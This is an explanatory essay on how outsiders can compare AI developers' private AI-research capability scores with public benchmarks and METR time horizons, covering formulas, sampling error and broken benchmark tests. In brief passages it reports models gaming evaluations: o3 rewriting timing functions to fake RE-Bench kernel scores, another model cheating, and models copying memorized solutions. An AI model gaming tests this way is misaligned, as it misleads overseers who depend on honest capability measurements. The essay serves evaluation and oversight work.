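# Checking AI developers' internal AI research scores against public benchmarks

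## What developers claim and what the public tests measure

AI research capability is a model's ability to do the engineering and research that improve AI systems, such as writing and debugging training code, running experiments, and reproducing published results. Developers also call it AI R&D capability or AI self-improvement capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have safety frameworks that call for testing models before release. Some of the tests come from internal suites, which are sets of tasks that a company keeps private and runs itself. The company publishes the scores in a system card, a report on the model's safety and capability tests that is released with the model.

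Outsiders can't repeat a company's test if its tasks are secret, but they can compare its scores with results from public benchmarks for the same kind of work. These benchmarks have published designs, others can run at least part of them, and researchers have fitted trends to several years of public results. Readers have some reason to trust a model's private scores if they agree with its public ones. If the scores disagree, either one of the measurements is wrong or the tests measure different things, and finding out which takes some work.

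### Why developers test for it

A model that can do AI research can help build its successor, which may be better at that research. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* covers a post in which OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement is not happening today and that the company should not pursue it until it is safe. OpenAI said it fears that AI would advance faster than people can understand or supervise, and that people would lose practical control over its development.

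A model that does research inside a company needs access to its code, its training infrastructure and a lot of computing power. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out that this access increases the damage a misbehaving model could do, for example by corrupting the next model's training data. They also want companies to report how far they have automated their research, because these figures could give governments and the public early notice that capabilities are accelerating.

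All three companies address the concern in their safety frameworks, though in different ways. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI must then meet its High standard of security controls. A model reaches "Critical" when it is a superhuman research scientist, or when it produces a generational improvement (OpenAI's example is the step from o1 to o3) in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

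That text is version 2, from April 2025, and may soon be replaced. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting it. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still applied the framework and linked to the April 2025 update when it designated Astra as its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but none specifically for self-improvement.

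Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. Delaney and colleagues note that the policy has a capability threshold for "high-stakes sabotage opportunities". A model gets more of these opportunities as Anthropic hands it more of the company's own research. The policy now relies on published risk reports, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards fall short. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which Delaney and colleagues cite, gives example mitigations for important internal uses in which a model might undermine human control. It also sets capability levels for machine-learning research at which Google considers stronger security.

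OpenAI's thresholds describe an effect on the company's research, or a kind of researcher, rather than a benchmark score, so somebody has to judge whether test results show that a model has reached one. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports that the two models handled well-specified coding tasks competently but did poorly on more open-ended work, so OpenAI concluded that they lacked the capability for the High threshold. Readers can follow this argument, but it is harder to check because some of the scores behind it come from private tests.

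*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes OpenAI for never saying what would count as a superhuman research scientist when models already outperform people at some narrow tasks. The essay also says that the system card for a later model, GPT-5.5, names outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement. If that is right, comparison with public results matters more for self-improvement than for other categories, because only OpenAI has tested it directly.

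### What an outsider sees

For a typical internal test, developers publish a score, a paragraph or two of description and sometimes the number of tasks. OpenAI's o3 card gives that number for the company's private interview questions but not for its test on internal code changes. Developers keep the tasks, grading code and failed runs private, along with most of the harness, meaning the software, tools, prompts and budget with which they ran the model. Without the failed runs, readers can't tell from the score whether a model failed because the task was beyond it, because it misread the format for calling a tool, or because the grader rejected a correct answer.

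Measures other than task suites have the same problem. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report that draws on TechCrunch, describes OpenAI's proposal to base capability limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. OpenAI published a history of its own models' perplexity values, but these come from its internal code and third parties cannot verify them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and that it misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. If perplexity is hard to compare despite its exact mathematical definition, pass rates on secret coding tasks are unlikely to be easier to compare.

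Timing also makes checking harder, because companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before the public sees them. Delaney and colleagues cite Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which staff had from 24 February 2026 and the company announced on 7 April. They expect the gap to widen if companies grow reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, since a release would help competitors. Outsiders would then have a score for a model they cannot run themselves.

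### The public benchmarks

Four public benchmarks often serve as yardsticks. They differ in their tasks and in how they compare models with people.

Of the public tests, RE-Bench is the closest to a researcher's daily work. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. *RE-Bench*, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, describes seven open-ended machine-learning problems, including speeding up a kernel (a low-level program for a graphics chip), running an experiment on scaling laws and fine-tuning the small language model GPT-2 to answer questions. Each problem starts from a working but mediocre solution. The participant, human or AI, tries to raise the score using a machine with one to six H100 chips and a way to measure progress.

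The human baseline is unusually good. The researchers collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts, who worked under the same conditions as the AI agents. Of these attempts, 82% scored above zero and 24% matched or beat the researchers' own strong reference solution, so the problems were hard but feasible. To compare people and agents fairly over longer periods, the researchers used best-of-k scoring, which adds up the time spent on several attempts and counts only the best result. Thirty-two hours of human effort can therefore mean four experts working eight hours each.

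A claim that a model beats experts on RE-Bench means little without the time budget. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents ran on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024. Most of their solutions scored close to zero, but they tried new solutions more than ten times as fast as people did and occasionally found excellent ones, including kernels that beat the work of all nine experts who attempted that problem. Wijk and colleagues warn that real research engineering is larger in scope, with vaguer goals and slower feedback.

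Those ratios are now out of date, and later runs had a new problem. According to OpenAI's o3 card, METR tested o3 in 2025 and found that it had successfully tampered with the scoring of the kernel problem in 5 of 24 runs. In some cases the model replaced the timing functions so that they recorded an implausibly short runtime. METR gave such runs a zero in its own time estimates, but an evaluator who did not read the runs would have recorded high scores. Another weakness of RE-Bench is that later models may have been trained on its environments and the agents' transcripts, which METR published.

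MLE-bench is a narrower test, which OpenAI assembled from 75 past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. The competitions provide a human baseline, because an agent's result can be judged by whether it would have earned a medal. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own AI engineering benchmark gives o1-preview top marks* reports the original result: o1-preview, running in an agent framework called AIDE, won at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions.

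The same model reached 34.1% when it had eight attempts at each competition, so reported scores of 17% and 34% may describe the same model on the same tasks. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, went from 8.7% to 11.8% when OpenAI extended its time from 24 to 100 hours, while extra graphics chips made little difference. The competitions and their winning solutions were on the public internet, so OpenAI ran a plagiarism detector on the agents' submissions and ran separate experiments to test for contamination (the presence of test tasks or answers in the training data). It also acknowledged that Kaggle problems come with clean data and a clear metric, which real research often lacks.

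OpenAI listed five tests of self-improvement in its April 2025 o3 system card but left out its own benchmark, MLE-bench. Readers therefore cannot count on an unbroken series of MLE-bench scores. The omission alone does not show that OpenAI had abandoned the benchmark, since the company can leave a test out of one card and put it back in the next.

PaperBench tests whether a model can reproduce research. The model receives one of 20 papers selected for spotlight or oral presentations at ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, and must write the code from scratch and get the experiments to run. No simple test can decide whether a paper has been replicated, so OpenAI wrote a rubric for each one that splits the job into smaller and smaller parts. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 items that a grader can mark separately, or about 416 per paper. A model can therefore score fairly well without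 completely replicating any paper.

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues introduced the test in *PaperBench* (2025) and reported a score of 21.0% for the best agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also had machine-learning PhDs attempt some of the papers, and the models did not outperform them. OpenAI's card from the same spring listed scores of 24% for o4-mini, 23% for o1 and 18% for o3. The order is odd because o3 was the newest and largest of the company's reasoning models, and a version of it had just set a record on another coding benchmark. Predictions of o3's private scores based on PaperBench alone would have been too low.

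*SWE-Lancer* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on ordinary software work rather than research. It used more than 1,400 freelance jobs from the website Upwork, for which clients had paid a total of $1 million, and found that the models of the time could not solve most of them. In the coding tasks, the model must fix an issue in a real codebase, and OpenAI grades the result with end-to-end tests that professional engineers wrote by hand and the model never sees. In the management tasks, the model reads several proposals for the same fix and must pick the one the real manager chose. The benchmark has no human pass rate, but each job's price links it to human work, since someone did the job for that sum.

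OpenAI's card gives a total possible payout of $453,800 for Diamond, the public portion of SWE-Lancer. The o3 release candidate earned $86,100 without web browsing, about 19% of the total. A version of o3 with browsing had the best pass rate on the coding tasks, 55%, but earned less, $76,250. On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released a corrected version of the benchmark that fixed faults in the earnings results and removed the need for an internet connection, and it recalculated the card's numbers to match. SWE-Lancer scores from before and after that date are therefore not comparable.

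These results don't show how a late-2026 model would score. OpenAI marks the o3 card as describing a system no longer in production, and in 2025, scores of 24% on PaperBench and 19% of the SWE-Lancer payout left plenty of room for improvement. Current runs are needed to measure how much room remains. A 2025 score from either test is a fair comparison only for private scores from the same year.

Public benchmarks can also prove unreliable while still in use. OpenAI's five tests in the o3 card included SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must resolve issues from real open-source projects, and o3 scored 71%, a record at the time. In February 2026 OpenAI declared the benchmark useless as a measure of coding ability. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It had also found that frontier models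 had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified* in September 2026. If a private score agreed with SWE-bench Verified in 2025, that agreement is therefore weaker evidence of the private score's accuracy than it seemed at the time.

### Public does not mean independent

OpenAI built MLE-bench, PaperBench and SWE-Lancer. Only RE-Bench comes from outside the companies that build the models. When OpenAI reports that a model did poorly on both its private suite and PaperBench, it has designed both tests and produced both scores, quite possibly with the same assumptions about what research work looks like. The matching results are some evidence that the model is weak at research, but weaker evidence than if separate organisations had designed and run the tests.

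OpenAI published MLE-bench and SWE-Lancer on GitHub, which helps others find faults in them and run them on other companies' models. An outsider may still be unable to reproduce a particular score. The o3 results of 71% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on SWE-Lancer's coding tasks came from "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests and which companies do not offer to the public. OpenAI also used its own harness. For models before o3-mini, the company ran SWE-bench Verified with a public tool called Agentless and allowed five tries at a patch. From o3-mini on, it used an internal tool and averaged over four tries. Part of the rise in scores from o1 to o3 may therefore come from the change of tool. The most useful public score for a cross-check is one that somebody else produced on the released model.

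### Time horizon and capabilities index

A single benchmark stops distinguishing between models once their scores approach the maximum, so researchers have looked for measures that stay useful longer. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR finds out how long people take on a range of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and estimates the length at which the model's success rate falls to the chosen level. A horizon of one hour at 50% means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour, regardless of how long the model itself works.

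OpenAI reports in its system card that the 50% time horizon was about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini. By early 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could give only a lower bound of "at least 16 hours", and in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) it calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Figures below that limit can also change. In March 2026, METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Anyone comparing an internal claim with a time horizon therefore needs to know which edition of METR's figures the horizon came from.

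A capabilities index uses a statistical model to combine an AI model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The best-known public one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 167 points on its page *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), compared with 125.8 for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. The points have meaning only within the scale, where the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Scores change slightly between editions of the tables (o1 has 142.3 points in one and 142.7 in another), too little to affect trends but enough to complicate close comparisons. A larger limitation here is that the ECI measures general capability. A model could improve sharply at AI research with little change in its score if the benchmarks in the index contain little research work.

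## How an internal score is compared with a public trend

Outsiders have four ways to check an internal score, depending on what the developer has published. The strongest is to compare one model's scores on the internal suite and a public benchmark. Because the model is the same, a surprising score must come from the tests or how they were run. One test may be harder than the other, so outsiders compare the gap between the two percentages with the gap for earlier models. Both scores must also come from the same version of the model, which is hard to establish when OpenAI tests unreleased "helpful-only" versions.

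Comparing how the two tests rank several models is less precise, but it needs no formula and works even if one test is much harder than the other. Two unrelated tests would rank three models in the same order by luck one time in six, and five models one time in 120. A matching order is still often weak evidence that the tests measure similar things, because newer models tend to beat older ones on almost everything. Exceptions to that pattern are more informative. For example, o3 scored below o1 on PaperBench in 2025, and an internal suite on which o3 also scores below o1 probably measures something similar.

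The change from one model to the next is a weaker basis for comparison because it combines the sampling error of both scores. For two models that score near 50% on 100 tasks each, the difference has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points, so a rise from 45% to 55% may be due to chance. The same rise in points can also reflect a larger improvement in some parts of the scale. Going from 45% to 55% removes less than a fifth of the failures, while going from 85% to 95% removes two-thirds.

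If an unreleased model has no public score, outsiders can only extend the trend from earlier models' results and see whether the internal score fits. This is the weakest check because the trend also has errors. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20. Internal scores of 10 and 50 hours would both have fallen within METR's interval.

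### The link between two scores

To turn a public score into an expected internal one, researchers borrow a formula from item response theory, a method from educational testing. It relates the chance of success to the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the task:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

Here p is the model's success rate, and the slope a sets how quickly p rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. The success rate is near 0% for models far below that point and near 100% for models far above it. The formula describes one task, but researchers also use it to approximate the average score over a whole benchmark. The slope then depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the score rises steeply once models reach that level.

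The formula becomes simpler in log-odds. The odds of success are p / (1 − p), so a 60% success rate means odds of 1.5, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. Rearranging the formula gives

log-odds = a(ability − difficulty)

Now suppose that a public and an internal test both measure the same ability. Each has its own slope and difficulty, but the model's ability is the same in both equations. Solving the public equation for ability and putting the result into the internal one gives

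internal log-odds = (a_int / a_pub) × public log-odds + a_int × (difficulty_pub − difficulty_int)

This equation describes a straight line. Its slope is the ratio of the two tests' slopes, and its constant depends on how much harder one test is than the other. The equation no longer includes ability, which is useful because nobody can observe it. As *BRIDGE* (2026) notes, ability and difficulty have no natural zero or unit, so researchers can shift and stretch their scale without changing any predicted score. *BRIDGE* ties the scale to the time people need for a task, which makes the numbers easier to interpret, but the line between two scores doesn't require this.

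The method needs models that have both an internal and a public score. One such model is enough to find the constant if the slopes are equal, and two are enough to find the slope as well. Readers need a third to check whether the line is wrong, so they can't test the method on a developer that has published internal scores for only one or two models.

The formula also assumes that scores run from 0% to 100%, which isn't true of every test. A model that guesses on four-option questions gets about 25%. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a version of the formula with a floor c for guessing. One converts the score to (score − c) / (1 − c) before using the straight line, so 40% on a four-option test becomes 20%. Broken tasks also change the range, because they keep the highest score a model can get without cheating below 100%.

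### How well the formula fits

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted the formula to public results. The researchers came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind paid for the work. They gave each of 179 models an ability and each of 38 benchmarks a difficulty and a slope, then adjusted these values so that the formula matched 1,324 scores as closely as possible. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its public capabilities index, and Anthropic has its own index.

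The formula explained about 86% of the variation in ten-fold cross-validation, which tests predictions on scores left out of the fit. The mean squared error was 0.0098, so a typical prediction missed by about 10 percentage points. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% did about as well as the S-shaped curve. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), which predicts missing scores from a few known ones, also uses a linear model and found no benefit from log-odds in its reported comparison. The choice between a line and a curve matters little for mid-scale scores, where the curve is nearly straight, but it can matter a lot near the ends.

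On SWE-bench Verified, Ho and colleagues also predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, a test with images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers see this pattern as weak evidence that companies optimise their models for different skills. An outsider relating internal scores to public ones should therefore fit the line to one developer's models where possible. A line fitted to every company's models might predict too low an internal coding score for Claude, and readers could mistake the difference for exaggeration by Anthropic.

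Scores on tests of AI research may be harder to predict than most benchmark scores. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) covers 54 benchmark measures for agents and predicts each from the others, partly with linear fits in log-odds. The typical error was about 6 points, but it was 22 points for ResearchCodeBench, which tests writing code for machine-learning research. If an internal research suite is as hard to predict as ResearchCodeBench, a 15-point gap between its score and a public coding score would not be unusual.

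Some scores predict time horizons better than others. Ho and colleagues' combined ability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, while SWE-bench Verified alone predicted the horizons worse than guessing their average. The team also used simulated data to test a method for detecting a sudden speed-up in AI progress. Under realistic conditions, the method detected a doubling of speed within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations without a speed-up. An internal score above a public trend, or an apparent bend in the trend itself, is therefore only a reason to look closer.

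### A worked example

Suppose Model A scores 40% on a public benchmark and 30% on its developer's internal suite. A newer model from the same developer, Model B, scores 60% on the public benchmark. What internal score would we expect for Model B?

If the two tests have equal slopes, moving from the public to the internal test multiplies every model's odds by the same factor. Model A's odds are 0.667 (40/60) on the public test and 0.429 (30/70) on the internal one, so the factor is 0.643. Model B's public odds are 1.5 (60/40). Multiplying by 0.643 gives internal odds of 0.964, or a score of 49%.

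If the developer reports 35% for B on a suite of 100 tasks, the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 44%. The prediction of 49% lies outside that interval, so the score counts as a mismatch. With 40 tasks, the interval runs from about 20% to 50%, and the same score is compatible with the prediction. Readers therefore need to know the number of tasks to judge whether the score is a mismatch.

The predicted 49% also has sampling error, which the comparison so far has ignored, because it is calculated from three other scores. If each of those scores also came from 100 tasks and the errors are independent, the 95% range for the prediction is about 32% to 66%. The reported 35% falls inside that range, so the result on 100 tasks no longer conflicts with the prediction. The range would be narrower if A and B took the same tasks, because some of the sampling error would then affect both models equally.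 A public benchmark with 500 tasks would also narrow the range, but it wouldn't reduce the error in A's internal score.

The assumption of equal slopes matters just as much. If the internal test has half the slope of the public one, B's expected score falls to 39%, and a score of 35% looks ordinary. If it has one and a half times the slope, the expected score rises to 59%. Model A alone isn't enough to estimate the slope, so in this example an outsider who called 35% suspicious would be relying on a guess about it.

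### Explaining a mismatch

Even if the gap is too large for these uncertainties to explain, it doesn't show that the developer misreported anything. Several explanations would produce the same gap, and each predicts something the others don't.

A gap between a score and its prediction could still be due to chance, because an outsider who compares dozens of scores will find some outside their 95% intervals. If it is, the score should move back towards the prediction when the developer adds tasks or repeats the runs. New tasks are the better test, because repeating the runs only averages out the model's own randomness. An outsider who can do neither can wait for the next model, since luck shouldn't push its score in the same direction.

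If the two tests measure different skills, the gap will persist and also appear on public tests. A model that does well on SWE-bench Verified but badly on a company's research tasks should also do badly on a public test of research, such as PaperBench. If it does well on PaperBench, a difference in skills is a poor explanation for the gap.

Contamination, in which test tasks end up in a model's training data, raises the model's score without making it more capable. It affects public tests more often, but it can also affect a suite that a company builds from its own code. A contaminated model will do better on old tasks than on new ones of the same difficulty, and it may be able to reproduce a solution when shown only the task's name.

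Developers also change which tasks they use. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* that the mix of easy and hard tasks can alter the gap between two models, or even reverse their order. If two models do equally well on easy tasks and one is much better at hard ones, a mostly easy test will make them look nearly equal. The researchers also prove that changing the mix can change the gap by at most L × W, where L is the fastest rate at which the gap changes with difficulty and W is the average distance that tasks would have to move along the difficulty scale to turn one mix into the other. In 10 of the 25 popular benchmarks they examined, W between the benchmark and an evenly spread one was at least a tenth of the whole scale. To find out whether a new subset caused a mismatch, the developer can score an old model on it. If the subset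 is the cause, the old model's score will move too, while its results on the tasks common to both versions will stay the same.

A new harness or a larger budget changes results on the same tasks. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) predicts coding results by estimating separate abilities for the model and its harness and adding them in log-odds. If the abilities do add this way, a better harness raises every model's log-odds by about the same amount, and running one old model with the new harness is enough to measure the shift. More attempts can matter as much as better tools. For example, eight attempts doubled o1-preview's MLE-bench score. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* avoids these differences by running every model with the same setup.

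Weak elicitation can only make a model look less capable than it is. If someone else gets a higher score from the same model by putting more work into prompts and tools, that suggests the original elicitation was weak. Transcripts also help detect this, because they may show runs that ended early. A company has some reason to stop at a low score if a high one would require costly safeguards, so an internal score below the public prediction deserves as much attention as one above it.

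Faulty grading can lower a score by rejecting correct work, or raise it by accepting incomplete work or missing cheating. Somebody has to read the model's submissions and grade a sample by hand to tell these errors from a lack of ability. In 2025, METR caught OpenAI's o3 rewriting timing functions, and it later found that another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also cheated.

Selective reporting can create a mismatch even when every score is accurate. A company can run ten tests and publish the six that suit it, or report only its best configuration. The mismatch should then shrink when someone counts all the tests and runs. Outsiders can look for tests that disappear from one system card to the next, though companies also drop tests for good reasons. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of optimisation or selective reporting by comparing benchmarks on which AI companies had published results with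 those on which they had not. Models appeared 0.12 ability units better on the first group, equal to two to three months of progress at the rate the team estimated, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. This is mildly reassuring about public scores, but it is not evidence about test suites that only a company can run.

Most of these checks need task-level results or transcripts. Ge and colleagues note that task-level results aren't public for many major agent benchmarks, citing the papers for MLE-bench, PaperBench and RE-Bench, among others. Outsiders can often use only old system cards, related public tests and the next model's score.

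### Two public benchmarks with faulty tests

The public benchmark may also be at fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit that led the company to abandon the benchmark. OpenAI ran o3 64 times on each of the 500 problems, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that o3 didn't solve consistently.

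Of the 138 problems, 35.5% had tests that required details missing from the task description, such as a particular function name. Another 18.8% had tests for extra features that the description didn't include, and 5.1% had other faults. The total of 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed. The 82 faulty problems are about 16% of all 500, and the engineers didn't audit the other 362.

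If nobody could solve those 82 problems honestly, the highest honest score on SWE-bench Verified would be about 84%. The best published score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, which looks like slow progress. In log-odds, the rise is 0.35 if the maximum score is 100%, but 1.25 if it is 84%. An internal suite that showed rapid improvement over those months would have seemed exaggerated by comparison, though broken tests in the public benchmark might have caused the difference.

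The true correction is probably smaller, because models did pass some of the faulty problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce original fixes or exact details of some tasks. Broken tests had therefore lowered scores while contamination raised them, but readers couldn't see either effect in the published percentages.

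OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but retracted the recommendation in July. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, marking 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task independently of the agents and marked 249 as broken, or 34.1%. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so both counts may be too low.

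Some of the broken tasks were too easy to pass because their tests checked too little. Human reviewers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Apart from these, the human reviewers found overly strict tests or incomplete or misleading descriptions in about 25% of tasks, and the agents in about 23%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an outside audit of the whole benchmark that found a similar share of tasks, 15% to 24%, unsolvable.

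A best score of 80.3% is hard to explain if about a quarter of the tasks reject honest solutions. By the human reviewers' count, at least about three dozen of the passes must have come from unfair tasks. The models may have guessed what the tests required or copied solutions, or the reviewers may have been too strict. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after it found some models copying solutions from the projects' commit histories.

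OpenAI has a conflict of interest in these audits because it sells models that compete on both benchmarks. But it published examples of faulty SWE-bench Verified problems that others can check, and the LessWrong audit supports its conclusion about SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's internal suites may have the same faults, particularly in tasks it made from real code changes.

### Passing the tests and writing usable code

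A test can work as intended and still measure something narrower than readers assume. METR examined this in its *Research Update* (2025) using 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' own tests in 38% of its runs. METR reviewers looked at 15 of Claude's submissions, four of which had passed, and found that none was ready for use. Common problems were missing tests, poor documentation and formatting errors. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each passing submission, while the original tasks had taken maintainers 1.3 hours. METR excluded runs in which the model had found the human solution on GitHub.

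In a larger follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR had four maintainers of three projects review 296 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that maintainers decide whether to merge. The requests came from five AI models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems. METR didn't tell the reviewers whether a person or a model had written the code.

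Maintainers don't always agree with past decisions, so METR also gave them 47 human solutions that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by that figure, so a model with 34% acceptance would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 points below those from the automatic tests, and roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests would not have been merged. Maintainers rejected some solutions for style, and others because the code broke something else or didn't fix the issue.

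For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR estimated a time horizon of about 50 minutes from the automatic tests and 8 minutes from the maintainers' decisions. The choice of grader may also affect rankings. GPT-5 had a slightly longer horizon than Claude Opus 4 on the tests (39 minutes to 35) but a shorter one based on the maintainers' decisions (2 minutes to 4). These estimates are rough because SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow range of task lengths. METR also found that maintainers' scores rose more slowly over time than test scores, but it considers that evidence weak. The difference mostly disappeared when METR included only models that were the best of their time.

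The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, and better prompts might have fixed many of the problems. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The study is also weak evidence about late-2026 models, but it shows that two graders can differ by 24 points on the same submissions. If a company's engineers judge an internal suite by hand and automatic tests grade the public benchmark, the difference in grading is enough to explain a gap of that size.

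### Why agreement is weak evidence

Internal and public scores can be expected to match even if the internal suite has little to do with AI research, because most benchmark scores rise together as models improve. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collects public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and finds that two underlying factors explain more than 90% of the variation in the parts of the table with complete data. For 27 newly released models, five known scores were enough to predict the others with a median error of 4.83 points. An internal score within five points of such a prediction may show only that the suite measures general ability.

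Two tests can also agree because they share flaws. If both use automatic graders that ignore code quality, both will overstate how much usable work a model can do. If both draw on open-source code that the model saw in training, contamination will raise both scores. A comparison of SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro in early 2026 would have had a similar problem, because both benchmarks contained broken tests.

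Small suites make agreement even more likely. In the invented example, a score of 35% on a 40-task suite would have been consistent with any prediction between 20% and 50%. A match is stronger evidence when the prediction was narrow and made before the result was known, or when the two tests used different kinds of grader. It is also stronger evidence on tests such as ResearchCodeBench, where a model's other scores predict the result poorly.

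## OpenAI's pull-request, interview and bottleneck tests

OpenAI is the easiest developer to check because its system cards report private and public tests of the same models. Between April 2025 and April 2026, the company built private tests from its job interviews, its employees' code changes, and research problems that had delayed its teams. It ran MLE-bench, PaperBench or SWE-Lancer alongside them, and METR measured the time horizons of some of the same models.

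The comparison is still imperfect. OpenAI replaced its tests so often that none covers the whole period, and for many results its text gives the models' ranking but not their scores.

### Interview questions

OpenAI made its interview test from its bank of interview questions for research engineers. The test has 97 multiple-choice questions and 18 self-contained coding problems. In April 2025, o3 and o4-mini solved nearly all the coding problems, and OpenAI concluded that this part seemed saturated. Every model since o1 had scored about the same on the multiple-choice part. OpenAI warned that an interview question takes about an hour, while real machine-learning research takes from a month to more than a year.

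METR's time horizon gives a rough idea of what o3 should have scored on one-hour tasks. METR first put the model's 50% horizon at an hour and a half, and its revised figures of January 2026 put it at 121 minutes, so o3 should succeed somewhat more than half the time. How much more depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's success rate drops from 50% to 20% when tasks become five times as long. Then

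expected log-odds = 0.86 × ln(horizon / task length)

and o3 should solve between 59% and 65% of one-hour tasks. A model with a true success rate of 65% would solve at least 17 of 18 problems less than once in 200 tries. Even with so few problems, chance is a poor explanation for a near-perfect score.

A better explanation is that interview problems are easier than engineering tasks that take the same time. OpenAI gives the model the unit tests in the interviews, so the model can check its code against them. In the company's other coding tests, the model never sees the tests used to grade it. Interview problems also tend to resemble published exercises, and o3 may have trained on many similar ones. The interview score is therefore weak evidence of AI research capability, and OpenAI did not claim otherwise.

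### Pull requests

In the OpenAI PRs test, a model has to reproduce a pull request that an OpenAI employee made. It receives a written description of what to do and the company's code as it was before the change. It edits the files with Python and command-line tools, and an attempt succeeds only if the result passes all the hidden unit tests for that task. People wrote the descriptions, the tests and some hints. OpenAI uses this test to measure progress towards models that could do the job of its research engineers.

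In April 2025, OpenAI reported 44% for o3 and 39% for o4-mini, but not the number of tasks. If the errors of the two scores are independent, the suite would need about 740 tasks for a five-point gap to be too large to attribute to chance. Without the task count, the scores are weak evidence that o3 does better than o4-mini on this test.

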